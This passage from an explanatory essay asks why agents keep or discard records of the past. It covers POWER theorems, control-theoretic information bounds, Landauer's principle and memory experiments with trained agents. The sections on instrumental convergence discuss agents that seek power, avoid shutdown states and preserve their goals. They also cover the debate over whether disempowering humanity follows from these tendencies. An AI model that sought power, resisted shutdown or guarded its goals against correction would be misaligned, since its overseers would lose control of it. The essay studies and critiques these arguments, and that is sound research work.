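The direction can also change if giving up the record opens other options sooner. Suppose the agent can trade the ticket for a voucher, which lets it choose between two snacks at the next step. Each choice again has its own random reward. The voucher raises POWER by (1 − γ)/6. The ticket gives more POWER only if γ² is greater than 1 − γ, so γ must be above about 0.62. The threshold rises to about 0.82 for a gate ten steps away and 0.97 for one a hundred steps away. The theorem for γ = 1 correctly ranks the ticket higher in all three cases, but it doesn't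 show how close to 1 γ must be.

POWER near γ = 1 also gives little weight to records that matter only once. If the agent could spend only one step inside the stadium before returning outside for good, the ticket's advantage would be (1 − γ)γ²/6. At γ = 0.99 this is only 0.0016, because one step is a tiny part of a long future. The ticket would still raise the agent's total expected reward by about 1/6, so the agent would have a reason to keep a free ticket. The cue in the corridor is such a record, since the agent needs it for only one turn.

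### Junctions and centres in a maze

In 2022 Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER in grid worlds, with help from Simon Suo. One was a maze with 31 open squares, where an agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square. The rewards are again drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

At γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at the junctions, lower in the corridors, and lowest at the dead ends, and it was roughly the same at every junction. An agent with this γ gives 99% of the weight to its next step. At a junction, it can choose the best of four squares, including its own, and expects a reward of about 0.8. It expects 0.75 in a corridor and 0.67 at a dead end.

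Far-sighted agents rank the squares differently. Harris compared two junctions with the same number of immediate options. The agent needs at least ten steps to reach the far corner of the maze from the first junction, but it can reach any square within seven steps from the second. With a long horizon, POWER was concentrated around the centre of the maze, so the second junction ranked higher. Harris varied γ from 0.01 to 0.99 to trace the change, and found the same contrast between short and long horizons in a less regular world with 220 squares.

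*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) describes a later experiment with two agents in the maze, which couldn't occupy the same square. One agent could trap the other in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance. At γ = 0.99, the first agent had the most POWER in positions from which it could do this. While varying γ, Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage became visible fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9, but they call this observation anecdotal and don't show the data.

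If the same pattern holds for records, a short-sighted agent will value a record that gives it more choices at the next step and be almost indifferent to one it can use only much later. At γ = 0.01, the ticket for a gate three steps away adds less than 0.00002 to POWER.

The experiments didn't test records. An agent in the maze can walk back to the central junction after leaving it, but an agent that burns a letter can't restore it. Turner and colleagues prove that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of two states differs by at most 1 − γ if the agent can move from either state to the other in one step. At γ = 0.99, the POWER of two neighbouring squares can therefore differ by no more than 0.01, whereas losing the ticket reduces POWER by 0.163. That loss would be at most 0.01 if the agent could replace the ticket in one step. With a long horizon, losing an irreplaceable record can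 therefore reduce POWER much more than losing one that the agent can easily recover.

### When the state already holds the past

Suppose the description of the world includes a log of every action the agent has taken, and nothing can erase it. Two different sequences of actions can then never lead to the same state, because their logs differ. The map of possible states becomes a tree that only branches. If the agent has the same number of actions everywhere and each leads to a different state, every part of the tree has the same shape. With independent rewards drawn from the same distribution, POWER is then equal in every state. (The tree is infinite, so the theorems for finite worlds don't cover it, but the formula still works.)

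In this world, burning the letter doesn't reduce the agent's options. Each sequence of later actions leaves a different log, so there are as many futures after burning the letter as after keeping it. This seems to be a serious problem for the argument, because adding a log doesn't change what the agent can do with the letter.

However, the log changes what a reward function can depend on. If rewards ignore the log, every choice is worth what it was without it, and the tendency to keep the letter returns. The tendency disappears only when rewards vary independently with every detail of the agent's past actions. Unlike a real record, the imagined log also keeps registering the agent's choices after the agent's body has been destroyed. A robot filmed by a security camera can't affect the recording after it is destroyed, so it loses options.

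The objection still shows that the result depends on how much information about the past the state already contains. If the state includes the whole past, no record can be lost, so an agent gains no options by keeping one. The argument applies only if information can be lost and the loss matters for some possible goals.

Goals about whole histories raise the same difficulty. For any sequence of actions, there is a goal that rewards exactly that sequence, such as twitching constantly or burning the letter on a Tuesday. No action is favoured on average across all such goals. One reply is that people give agents far more structured goals than these, so simpler goals should have more weight. This weighting may restore the tendency to preserve records, but it need not, because a simple goal can also depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent with such a goal may need records for a different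 reason, to check whether it has already done what the goal requires.

### Keeping a record today or keeping it for good

Gallow questions whether agents with different goals would tend to pursue the same means. He argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, a record can be useful but not worth the trouble of storing. This objection has less force when keeping the record has no drawbacks, since Gallow accepts that an ability without drawbacks never has negative instrumental value.

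Gallow then considers an agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. How much it likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes another, and no world is favoured in advance. These worlds include the agent's own choices, much as the action log does. He proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three possible actions, such as keeping a record, copying it and erasing it, the agent has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

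Even so, Gallow finds a bias toward actions that leave the agent more choices later. In his example, the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and taking a prize ends the game. The agent takes the first prize under only one plan and waits under all the others, so it will probably wait.

The same counting applies to a record that the agent may erase on any of ten days. The agent can erase it on one of those days or never, which gives eleven outcomes. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the probability that it keeps the record on the first day is 10/11, or 91%, but the probability that the record survives all ten days is 1/11, or 9%. A tendency to keep options open therefore doesn't imply that records last.

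The record's chance of survival depends on how many later outcomes require it. If the agent could use the record in 90 different ways after the tenth day, and each use counted as a separate outcome, the record would have a 90% chance of surviving the ten days. Gallow makes a similar point about an agent choosing between safety, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again whenever the agent survives. The bias toward later choices favours roulette.

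Harris likewise suggests, in a reply to a comment, that an agent would first accumulate POWER and then spend it as it commits to its particular goal. On this account, the agent might discard a record once it was sure its goal didn't require the record.

Gallow also describes a case in which an agent would pay to avoid information. An infallible predictor gave the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one over. Before choosing whether to hand one over, the agent can pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Suppose the agent chooses the action that would be the best news about its outcome. If it knows the prediction, it will refuse to hand over the paperclip, so the predictor will have given it nothing. If it doesn't know, it will hand one over and finish with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips. An agent that takes its own later choices as given will therefore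 pay to stay ignorant. If it could commit itself to handing over the paperclip whatever it learned, it would finish with 99, and the information would do no harm. An agent that can't commit itself would be worse off with a free record of the prediction than with no record.

A record of the agent's own goal is a special case. Gallow finds that in many simple decisions, an agent with random desires tends to keep them. In his main example, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two outcomes, while changing them leads to one fixed outcome. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, the agent keeps its desires two thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that giving up a goal isn't a failure to take the means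 to a goal the agent has. If so, rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep a record of its past goals.

### Whose goals count?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems don't support the claim that artificial agents would permanently disempower humanity. That claim is much stronger than the claim that agents tend to keep records, but several of his objections apply to both.

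The theorems establish a preference for keeping options open, but they don't show how much an agent would give up to do so. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about power: a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors. Keeping a record directly keeps an option open, so the argument for records doesn't need the further step from options to resources. But if the preference for keeping the record is weak, even a small penalty for maintaining it could outweigh that preference.

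Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an agent. They give equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards, while real designers choose rewards for a purpose. For example, a company that has to delete customers' data after 30 days could reward its agent for deleting it. And an agent that already has a reward function has no reason to consider how it would have behaved if the rewards were rearranged, so it can throw the ticket away if its goal makes the stadium worthless.

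Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but they reply that it may still be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Applied to records, this reply is stronger when the designer hasn't thought about them than when the designer knows which ones matter.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the counting itself. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down, and most reward functions favour the rooms because shutdown is a single state with no further options. Thorstad replaces shutdown with a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies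 that most reward functions favour entering the network.

If a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as much the same, counting states doesn't predict its behaviour. If it would instead enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep it harmless. Similarly, the 90 uses of the record make it likely to survive only if the agent's possible goals distinguish between those uses. Showing that they do requires evidence about goals, which the theorem doesn't provide.

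### Optimal agents and trained agents

Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over.

The theorems assume full observability, which limits what they can show about records as information. An agent that sees the whole state can't learn anything about it from a diary. In the example, the ticket has value because the gate won't open without it, not because the agent learns anything from it. To account for the value of a diary that reveals hidden facts, the model would have to treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state.

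An optimal policy can also use options that no real agent would find. Turner and colleagues describe a state with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ possible actions, only two of which lead to certain valuable places. An optimal agent knows which two, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never discover them. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows about. An archive in a script that an agent can't read, and doesn't know how to learn, then adds nothing to its POWER, even if an optimal agent could use the archive for thousands of goals.

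Thorstad quotes a later paper in which Turner and Prasad Tadepalli conjecture that the theory extends to trained agents. They suggest that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond the formal results and needs a detailed argument. To cover records, the argument would also have to show that training teaches an agent what its records are useful for. An agent that never had to use an old record during training may discard one that an optimal agent would keep.

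## What happens to information about the past when an agent steers the world to a goal?

An agent may keep a record because doing so leaves more options open, but reaching a goal often destroys evidence of how things began. Suppose a robot has to bring a marble to slot 1 of a four-slot tray, and the marble is equally likely to start in any slot. The starting slot X has 2 bits of entropy. The final slot X′ is always slot 1, so it has 0 bits of entropy and contains no information about X.

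In general, I(X; X′) can't exceed H(X′). If a clumsier robot leaves the marble in slot 1 or slot 2 with equal probability, the marble's position can contain at most 1 bit of information about the start.

The agent erases information about the past only from what it controls. A thermostat that holds a room at exactly 20 °C removes every sign of the weather from the room's temperature, but the gas meter still shows that the week was cold.

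### How much a controller has to know

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare controllers that observe a system before acting with blind controllers that don't. They prove that

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C),

where C is the signal that selects the controller's action. B is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove, using the same actions, from any distribution of starting states. Each bit of information therefore allows a controller to remove at most one bit more than B.

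The proof has four steps.

1. Take only the runs in which the signal has a particular value c. The controller does the same thing in all of them, so a blind controller that always acted this way would do equally well from the same starting states. Therefore H(X′ | c) ≥ H(X | c) − B.
2. Averaging over the signals gives H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − B.
3. Knowing the signal can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C).
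4. It follows that H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X | C) + B, which equals I(X; C) + B.

Suppose the slots form a ring and the robot can only move the marble forward by zero, one, two or three slots. Each of these moves takes different starting slots to different final slots, so a blind robot can't reduce the entropy and B is 0. The robot therefore needs all 2 bits about the start to bring the marble to slot 1 every time. If its sensor shows only whether the marble is in the first two slots or the last two, it can move the marble forward two slots when it is in the last two. This removes 1 bit of entropy and leaves the marble in slot 1 or 2.

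Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a system with two equally likely states and an unreliable sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the controller can remove 0.53 bits of entropy from the system, exactly the amount of information that the sensor supplies.

A robot that can tilt the tray doesn't need a sensor, because the marble rolls to slot 1 from anywhere. B is then 2 bits, and the theorem doesn't require the robot to have any information. So an observer who sees only that the marble always ends up in slot 1 can't conclude that the robot sensed the marble's position first.

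B is the best a blind controller could do across all starting distributions, not just the one the robot faces. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, shows why the difference matters with an example that also works for the marble. Suppose the robot has to name the marble's slot. If it is right, the marble goes to slot 1, and otherwise it lands at random in slot 2, 3 or 4. The marble starts in slot 1 or 2 with equal probability. A blind robot does best by naming slot 3 or 4, which is always wrong, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.58. If B were the blind robot's result from this start, −0.58, a robot with 1 bit of information could remove at most 0.42 bits, but a robot that sees the marble removes the whole bit. The correct value of B is 0, which a blind robot achieves when the starting slot is certain.

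The theorem can also greatly underestimate how much information a controller has. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a controller sees four bits of a five-bit string and removes 2.17 bits of entropy. A blind controller could remove up to 1 bit, so the theorem shows only that this one has at least 1.17 bits of information.

If the robot looks at the marble some time before moving it, it must keep what it saw in memory until it moves the marble. The theorem doesn't require the robot to remember anything after that, and covers only one action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports similar results for repeated actions, but *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar result holds when the best action depends on remembering earlier states.

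### Where the bits go

At the microscopic level, the laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of the whole world never become the same state. If the marble's state no longer depends on which of the four positions it started in, the state of something else must depend on it. The table describes the robot moving the marble around the ring, with entropies in bits.

| Stage | Marble's slot | Robot's memory | Both together |
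|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After looking | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After moving the marble | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After clearing the memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the robot looks, the joint entropy of the marble and the memory is still 2 bits because the memory is a copy of the marble's position. Once the robot moves the marble, the memory is the only record of where the marble started. When the robot clears its memory, the 2 bits have to go into the surroundings, usually as heat. Touchette and Lloyd's earlier proof of their bound, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, is based on this conservation of entropy.

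Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a machine can reversibly erase one of two copies if it knows that they are identical. The robot could clear its memory this way before it moves the marble, using the marble as the second copy, but once the marble is in slot 1, there is no second copy.

Bennett also points out that a machine can lose information without an explicit command to delete it. Suppose a program has one routine for "left" and another for "right", and both finish by resetting the machine and returning to the same instruction. From then on, the machine's state doesn't show which routine it ran.

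Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, sets a minimum on the work needed to lose information this way. Erasing one random bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so clearing the robot's memory takes at least 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), the average work can be lower if the memory's two states are physically unequal.

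In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) studied a one-bit memory made from a tiny vibrating cantilever, whose position on either side of a midpoint represents 0 or 1. They had already come within 1% of Landauer's minimum work, 0.69 kT, by erasing the bit very slowly. Faster erasure takes more work. By their formula for slow erasures, one that lasts ten oscillations takes about 1.1 kT.

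*Information Is Not Physical* (2026) stresses that Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, not for keeping it in memory. The principle therefore doesn't explain the upkeep penalty that made short-sighted planners drop the cue in the corridor. It even gives an agent with spare memory a slight reason to keep old records. But if the robot repeats its task 1,000 times, a complete log of starting slots takes 2,000 bits, while the task needs only 2 bits at a time. A robot with a 2-bit memory has to erase each record to make room for the next.

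These amounts of energy are too small to affect the design of an ordinary computer, which dissipates far more than the minimum. They matter more for molecular machines such as the motor protein kinesin. One molecule of its fuel, ATP, releases about 29 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

### The energy wasted by useless memory

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, relate wasted energy to what a system remembers. They consider a system in contact with a heat bath, whose state s responds to a changing signal x. Its memory at time t is I(sₜ; xₜ), the information that its state contains about the current signal. Its predictive power is I(sₜ; xₜ₊₁), the information that the same state contains about the next signal. When the signal changes, the average work dissipated is

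W = kT [ I(sₜ; xₜ) − I(sₜ; xₜ₊₁) ],

with information measured in natural units (one bit is about 0.69). So the work lost at each change equals the part of the memory that doesn't help predict the next signal, in units of kT.

The result follows from the system's free energy, which is its average energy minus kT times the uncertainty about its state, given the signal. When the signal changes and the system hasn't yet responded, the work done on the system equals the change in its average energy. The dissipated work is this work minus the change in free energy, so the energy terms cancel and leave kT [ H(sₜ | xₜ₊₁) − H(sₜ | xₜ) ], which equals the formula above.

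Suppose the signal is 0 or 1 and has a 10% chance of flipping at each step. A system that copies it almost perfectly has about 1 bit of memory and 0.53 bits of predictive power. The other 0.47 bits correspond to about 0.33 kT of dissipated work per step. If the signal were a fresh coin toss each time, the dissipated work would be about 0.69 kT per step.

The system loses more energy as it settles after each change, so the total non-predictive information over a whole run gives only a minimum for the dissipated work. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that this minimum depends on the assumption that settling lowers the system's free energy. In the simple models studied in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018), non-predictive information accounts for all the dissipation when the signal changes extremely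 slowly, but only part of it otherwise.

### Does efficiency favour forgetting?

An agent that needs to predict only the next step doesn't always save energy by forgetting everything else. Suppose a system stores the letter from the stream that shows a letter, nine dashes and the same letter again. When the first dash appears, the system's memory holds 1 bit about the current signal and no information about the next one, so it dissipates kT ln 2. While the dashes continue, the signal doesn't vary, so both terms in the formula are 0 and holding the letter wastes no energy.

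When the letter returns, the system's state contains 1 bit of information about the next signal and none about the current one. The formula gives −kT ln 2, which cancels the earlier loss. A system that forgot the letter during the dashes would have the same initial loss but would not recover it.

Whether a system has reason to avoid storing the letter therefore depends on the period over which its efficiency is measured. A system that minimised only the work dissipated at the next step would avoid storing it, since the gain comes ten steps later, but one that minimised the total over the whole cycle would not have that reason. Still and colleagues' definition of memory includes only the current signal, so "non-predictive" information doesn't mean all the information the system has about its past.

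The theorem also doesn't cover agents that steer the world, because it assumes the system doesn't influence the signal. And it doesn't show that efficient systems must remember anything, because a system with no memory has no non-predictive information either. Still and colleagues' conclusion applies only to systems that have some memory, and it says that this memory must be predictive for the system to be as efficient as possible.

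### When the surroundings do the remembering

An agent's surroundings can also store information about the past, so the agent doesn't have to. *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* points out that when an agent has no memory, all the information connecting the past to the future passes through the world outside it. An agent with memory carries some of that information itself.

Martin and colleagues define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a particular, different observation earlier. A folded page is an artifact if the reader must have seen that page unfolded first. In the corridor, an arrow that the agent draws only after a left cue is an artifact of that cue. The plain view of the junction is also an artifact, because the agent must have seen the corridor to get there, but it doesn't show which cue came first. An arrow that is wrong 10% of the time isn't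 an artifact, although it carries 0.53 bits of information about the cue.

Their Artifact Reduction Theorem concerns a history H with m observations, at least one of which is an artifact of another. Removing the earlier observation gives a shorter history H′ with m − 1 observations, and

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′),

where Oₜ₊₁ is the next observation. The shorter history predicts the next observation equally well, because the artifact already determines what the missing observation was. Several artifacts allow several removals, as long as they refer to different observations.

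By the theorem, the record can contain fewer observations with the same entropy, because the removed observation was already certain given the rest. In practice, an agent saves memory when it can see the artifact at the moment it needs the information. The proof assumes that the artifact shows when the earlier observation occurred. A folded corner shows that the reader saw the unfolded page, but not how long ago.

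### Paths in a grid

Martin and colleagues tested the idea on agents that had to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. An agent saw only its own square and the eight around it, each with a faint pattern of random dots. It received a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal. In some versions, the floor also showed a path or a set of landmarks.

The agents chose actions from their current view alone. The researchers measured an agent's capacity by its number of learnable weights. They counted memory as externalised if a smaller agent with a visible path did at least as well as a larger agent without one. The table shows the average total reward over 30 runs for simple agents with 16 to 576 weights per action.

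| What the floor shows | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

Agents with 16 weights and a visible shortest path did about as well as agents with 400 weights and no path. But the researchers drew that path, so it guided the agent without recording anything about the agent's past. Landmarks also helped all but the smallest agents, perhaps because they made places easier to tell apart. These results show that useful surroundings can reduce the capacity an agent needs, whether or not they store information about its past.

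The fading trail is closer to a real memory because it shows where the agent has been, but its benefit was much smaller. It passed the researchers' test in one case, where agents with 256 weights and a trail did better than agents with 400 weights and no trail. That comparison was easier to pass because agents with 400 weights scored lower than agents with 256 when neither had a trail.

### Traces that nobody chose to leave

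The environment in this experiment drew a trail each time an agent moved, and the agents couldn't prevent it. Martin and colleagues call this memory unintentional and leave open whether agents can learn to make useful traces on purpose.

An agent can leave traces like these without planning to, however short its planning horizon. The traces can also outlast that horizon. The agents had a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 steps. Under the published settings, about 0.7% of the trail disappears at each step, so half of any stretch is still visible after about 100 steps.

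If leaving a mark takes effort, the storage rule applies again. With γ = 0.8, an agent ten steps from the junction should give up at most γ¹⁰/2, or about 0.054, to make a mark that it will see all the way there. If a planner looks only five steps ahead and has no estimate of what lies beyond, it won't give up anything to make the mark.

A visible mark has one advantage over a cue held in memory, because the planner's value estimate can account for the mark even if it uses only the current observation. To value a stored cue, the estimate would need the memory state as an input.

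Whether a trace lasts also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. A delivery robot that crosses a dusty floor leaves wheel marks that may last for weeks, because its goal doesn't involve the floor. A cleaning robot on the same floor removes its own marks along with any others, even if it plans only as far as the next patch of dust.

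## What do trained agents remember?

Researchers can examine a trained agent's memory state directly, but finding a record there doesn't show why the agent has it. Training may have taught the agent to keep that record instead of something else, or engineers may have built a memory that keeps everything. A high score on a memory test shows that an agent can remember what the task requires, but not what it would keep if it had a choice.

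### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) placed simulated agents in 3D copies of real houses and gave each agent the coordinates of a goal. The agents couldn't see or feel the walls and could sense only their own movements, which gave their position relative to the starting point. At each step, an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it had up to 2,000 steps to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal.

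The agents used an LSTM, the same kind of recurrent network that Bakker used in the T-maze. They trained for about two billion steps in 483 simulated environments. The reward at each step was the reduction in walking distance to the goal, minus a penalty of 0.001, and stopping at the goal earned 2.5. Neither the reward nor the network's design referred to maps.

In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, mostly by following walls. They scored 62.9% for efficiency, where 100% would mean taking the shortest path every time. A simple hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall in the way scored only 46%, even with advice on whether to go left or right at each wall. Agents that could use only their latest observation almost never reached the goal.

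To find out how far back the memory reached, the researchers rebuilt it from only the last k observations, as if the run had begun k steps earlier. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000, or 89 metres of walking. This figure is imprecise because an agent might never have taken the same route from that later starting point, so the researchers also trained agents with limited memory. Agents limited to 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train, still performed worse than those with unlimited memory.

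The agents' discount factor was 0.99, which gave them an effective horizon of 100 steps, so their memories went back much further than they planned ahead. Memory length and horizon are separate, as in the passive T-maze. Remembering a wall it hit 1,000 steps ago can help an agent choose a step that brings it closer to the goal now. The agents learned from stretches of 256 steps at a time, so they probably kept some information for longer than training could directly reward, as any recurrent network can.

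The study used only one discount factor for these agents, so it can't show whether less patient agents would have remembered less.

### Maps and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues then trained separate networks, called decoders, to recover facts from the agents' memory states without affecting the agents. One decoder drew a floor plan of the area near the agent's route. The researchers scored each plan by dividing the floor area that was open in both the plan and the real house by the area that was open in either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network led along the same route. Some plans correctly showed places the agent had never entered. For example, when an agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall, as in a corridor. These additions came partly from patterns the decoder itself had learned about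 typical houses.

The researchers also copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, which then made the same journey. The second agent scored 85.0% for efficiency, compared with the first agent's 62.9%. A second agent with a blank memory scored 13 points less than one with the copied memory, so the copy accounts for only 13 points of the 22-point gap. The copied memory helped just as much on the return journey, which suggests that it held more than a list of moves.

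Another decoder estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, its typical error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received a memory from an unrelated run. It made larger errors for positions on detours, where the agent had wandered off in a loop and come back. In a sample of 216 runs, 62% contained at least one detour, and the average detour took 101 steps.

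One would expect this pattern if training preserves only the parts of the past that affect later choices. Once an agent has found the way onward, it no longer needs the details of a loop that led nowhere. But decoding gives only a lower limit on what an agent remembers, so a better decoder might recover more about the detours.

With the same method, the decoder predicted the agent's position ten steps ahead better than chance, but it did no better than chance at longer range. The memory state therefore contained much more information about where the agent had been than about where it would go. This doesn't measure how far ahead the agent planned, because its future path also depended on walls it hadn't yet found.

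The results were less clear for agents with a depth camera. The trained agent's memory gave slightly worse maps than an untrained network's on the floor-plan measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but it did better on a second measure. A sighted agent may have less reason to remember a wall because it can look at it again. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. Blind agents trained in a single house found an easier solution by memorizing the house's shortest paths, and they then failed every test in other houses. Their knowledge of the house was in the network's fixed weights, not in a record of the current run.

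### Learning what to drop

Unlike the blind agents, the agents in *Beyond Sliding Windows* must decide explicitly what to remember. Each agent has a fixed number of memory slots and chooses which item to drop whenever a new observation arrives. Training reinforces these choices with the same rewards it uses for the agent's movements.

In the T-maze, two slots are enough, one for the cue and one for the current view. *Beyond Sliding Windows* trained agents in a maze of length 16 and then tested them in a maze of length one million. Agents that had two slots and learned what to drop always turned the correct way, whether they used a recurrent network, a transformer or a simple feedforward network. Agents with a 16-slot sliding window, which was enough for the training maze, failed the test.

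In effect, the learned rule drops the corridor views and keeps the cue. It doesn't depend on how much time has passed, so it can keep the cue for far longer than any training episode lasted. Results were similar for a simulated robot arm whose goal changed every 50 steps and was visible for only the first two. With four slots and a learned rule for what to drop, the arm could still reach a goal it had last seen a million steps earlier.

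The researchers also counted the steps on which the cue was missing from memory, and distinguished agents that never stored the cue from agents that stored it and later dropped it. With the same number of slots, agents spent more steps without the cue in longer mazes. Adding slots reduced the number of these steps. This count is close to a direct measure of retention, because the stack holds the full bit about which side is rewarded whenever it contains the cue.

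These experiments are good evidence that the agents learned to prefer the cue, because they could have kept another view of the wall instead. But each slot had to hold something, so the agents never had to give up reward to keep the cue. The main comparisons varied maze length and the number of slots, so they don't show how the preference changes with the discount factor.

The agents also discarded information that would have improved their predictions. An agent that holds only the cue and the current view can't tell how far along the corridor it is. In a corridor with three identical positions, it has to assign all three the same value, (γ + γ² + γ³)/3. At γ = 0.9, this is 0.81, while the true value at the first position is 0.73. The error does no harm because the best action is the same at all three positions.

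### Replacing an old cue

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* tested whether agents could replace an outdated cue in chains of up to ten corridors. Agents received a reward of 1 for a correct turn, -1 for a wrong turn, and -0.01 for every other step.

The researchers compared an LSTM with three newer memory designs and an agent without memory. The LSTM's "forget gate" learns when to clear parts of its memory. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores traces that fade exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) learns which parts of its memory to strengthen or weaken. GTrXL is a transformer that keeps a cache of the last 100 steps. The table shows the percentage of test runs each agent completed successfully, averaged over ten training runs.

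| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, of 5 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10, of 5 steps each | 100 | 100 | 23 | 61 | 0 |
| 10, of 10 steps each | 83 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, of random length up to 10 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 57 | 24 |
| 3, of random length up to 10 | 98 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 10, of random length up to 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that guessed at every junction would complete one corridor 50% of the time, three 12.5% of the time and ten about 0.1% of the time. FFM did well when every corridor had the same length but failed when the lengths varied and there was more than one cue. The LSTM succeeded in both cases.

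*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to learned forgetting. In another comparison, a recurrent network without gates handled fewer changes to the task than the LSTM. A GRU, which has simpler gates than an LSTM, fell between the two. This supports the explanation, although the networks differ in more than their ability to forget.

On a second task, the LSTM lost its advantage. An agent had to fetch coloured cubes from a grid, but it could see their colours only at certain moments. With one cube, the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time and the three newer designs always succeeded. With three cubes, which sometimes jumped to new positions, every agent scored zero. The agents trained for only two million steps, about a thousandth as many as the blind navigators, so they may have failed because they trained too little.

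These scores measure ability, because the task requires the agent to replace its cues. They do not measure the effect of the horizon, since each design kept the same discount factor throughout (0.995 for GTrXL and 0.99 for the others).

### Having a record without using it

GTrXL did no better than guessing in a single five-step corridor, even though its cache was long enough to include the cue. The researchers suggest that its training was unstable because rewards were rare. A poor score doesn't prove that an agent has lost the information it needed.

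The same problem affects agents built on language models. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MemoryArena, a set of 701 tasks that each extend over several sessions. In a shopping task, for example, an agent might have to buy a stand that fits the television it bought in an earlier session. In a travel task, people join a group one at a time and ask for things like dinner with a particular member on the second day.

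The researchers gave the language model GPT-5-mini different kinds of memory. With the complete transcript of earlier sessions, it completed 16% of tasks, averaged over five categories. With a system that searched past sessions for text similar in meaning to the current request, it completed 20%. With each of five dedicated memory systems, which store condensed or reorganised versions of past sessions, it completed between 12% and 14%. No agent completed a travel task, and success rates fell in later sessions whatever memory the agent had.

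Having the whole transcript was sometimes a disadvantage. On web searches, where the record of a task averaged more than 120,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini succeeded 6% of the time with the transcript and 28% with a simple keyword search. In one case, the agent with the transcript correctly understood that the first question asked for a doctor's name. The last question asked about the same doctor in more detail, but the agent answered with the name of a ship. Its transcript contained a lot of irrelevant material about shipwrecks.

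He and colleagues found that agents sometimes failed to remember information and sometimes failed to use information they had. Their main results come from models released in 2025, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do. The scores also don't measure what the models would prefer to keep, because engineers designed the rules for storing and retrieving text.

### Storing less with a better model of the world

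An agent can sometimes work out a past event instead of storing it. For example, if it knows that doors in a building stay open, it only has to record that it opened one to work out that the door was still open an hour later.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemoWM*, built a memory system on this idea for agents that use websites and other computer interfaces. The system turns each observation into a list of codes, and a world model predicts each code from earlier observations and actions. The system stores a code if

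e × V ≥ λH,
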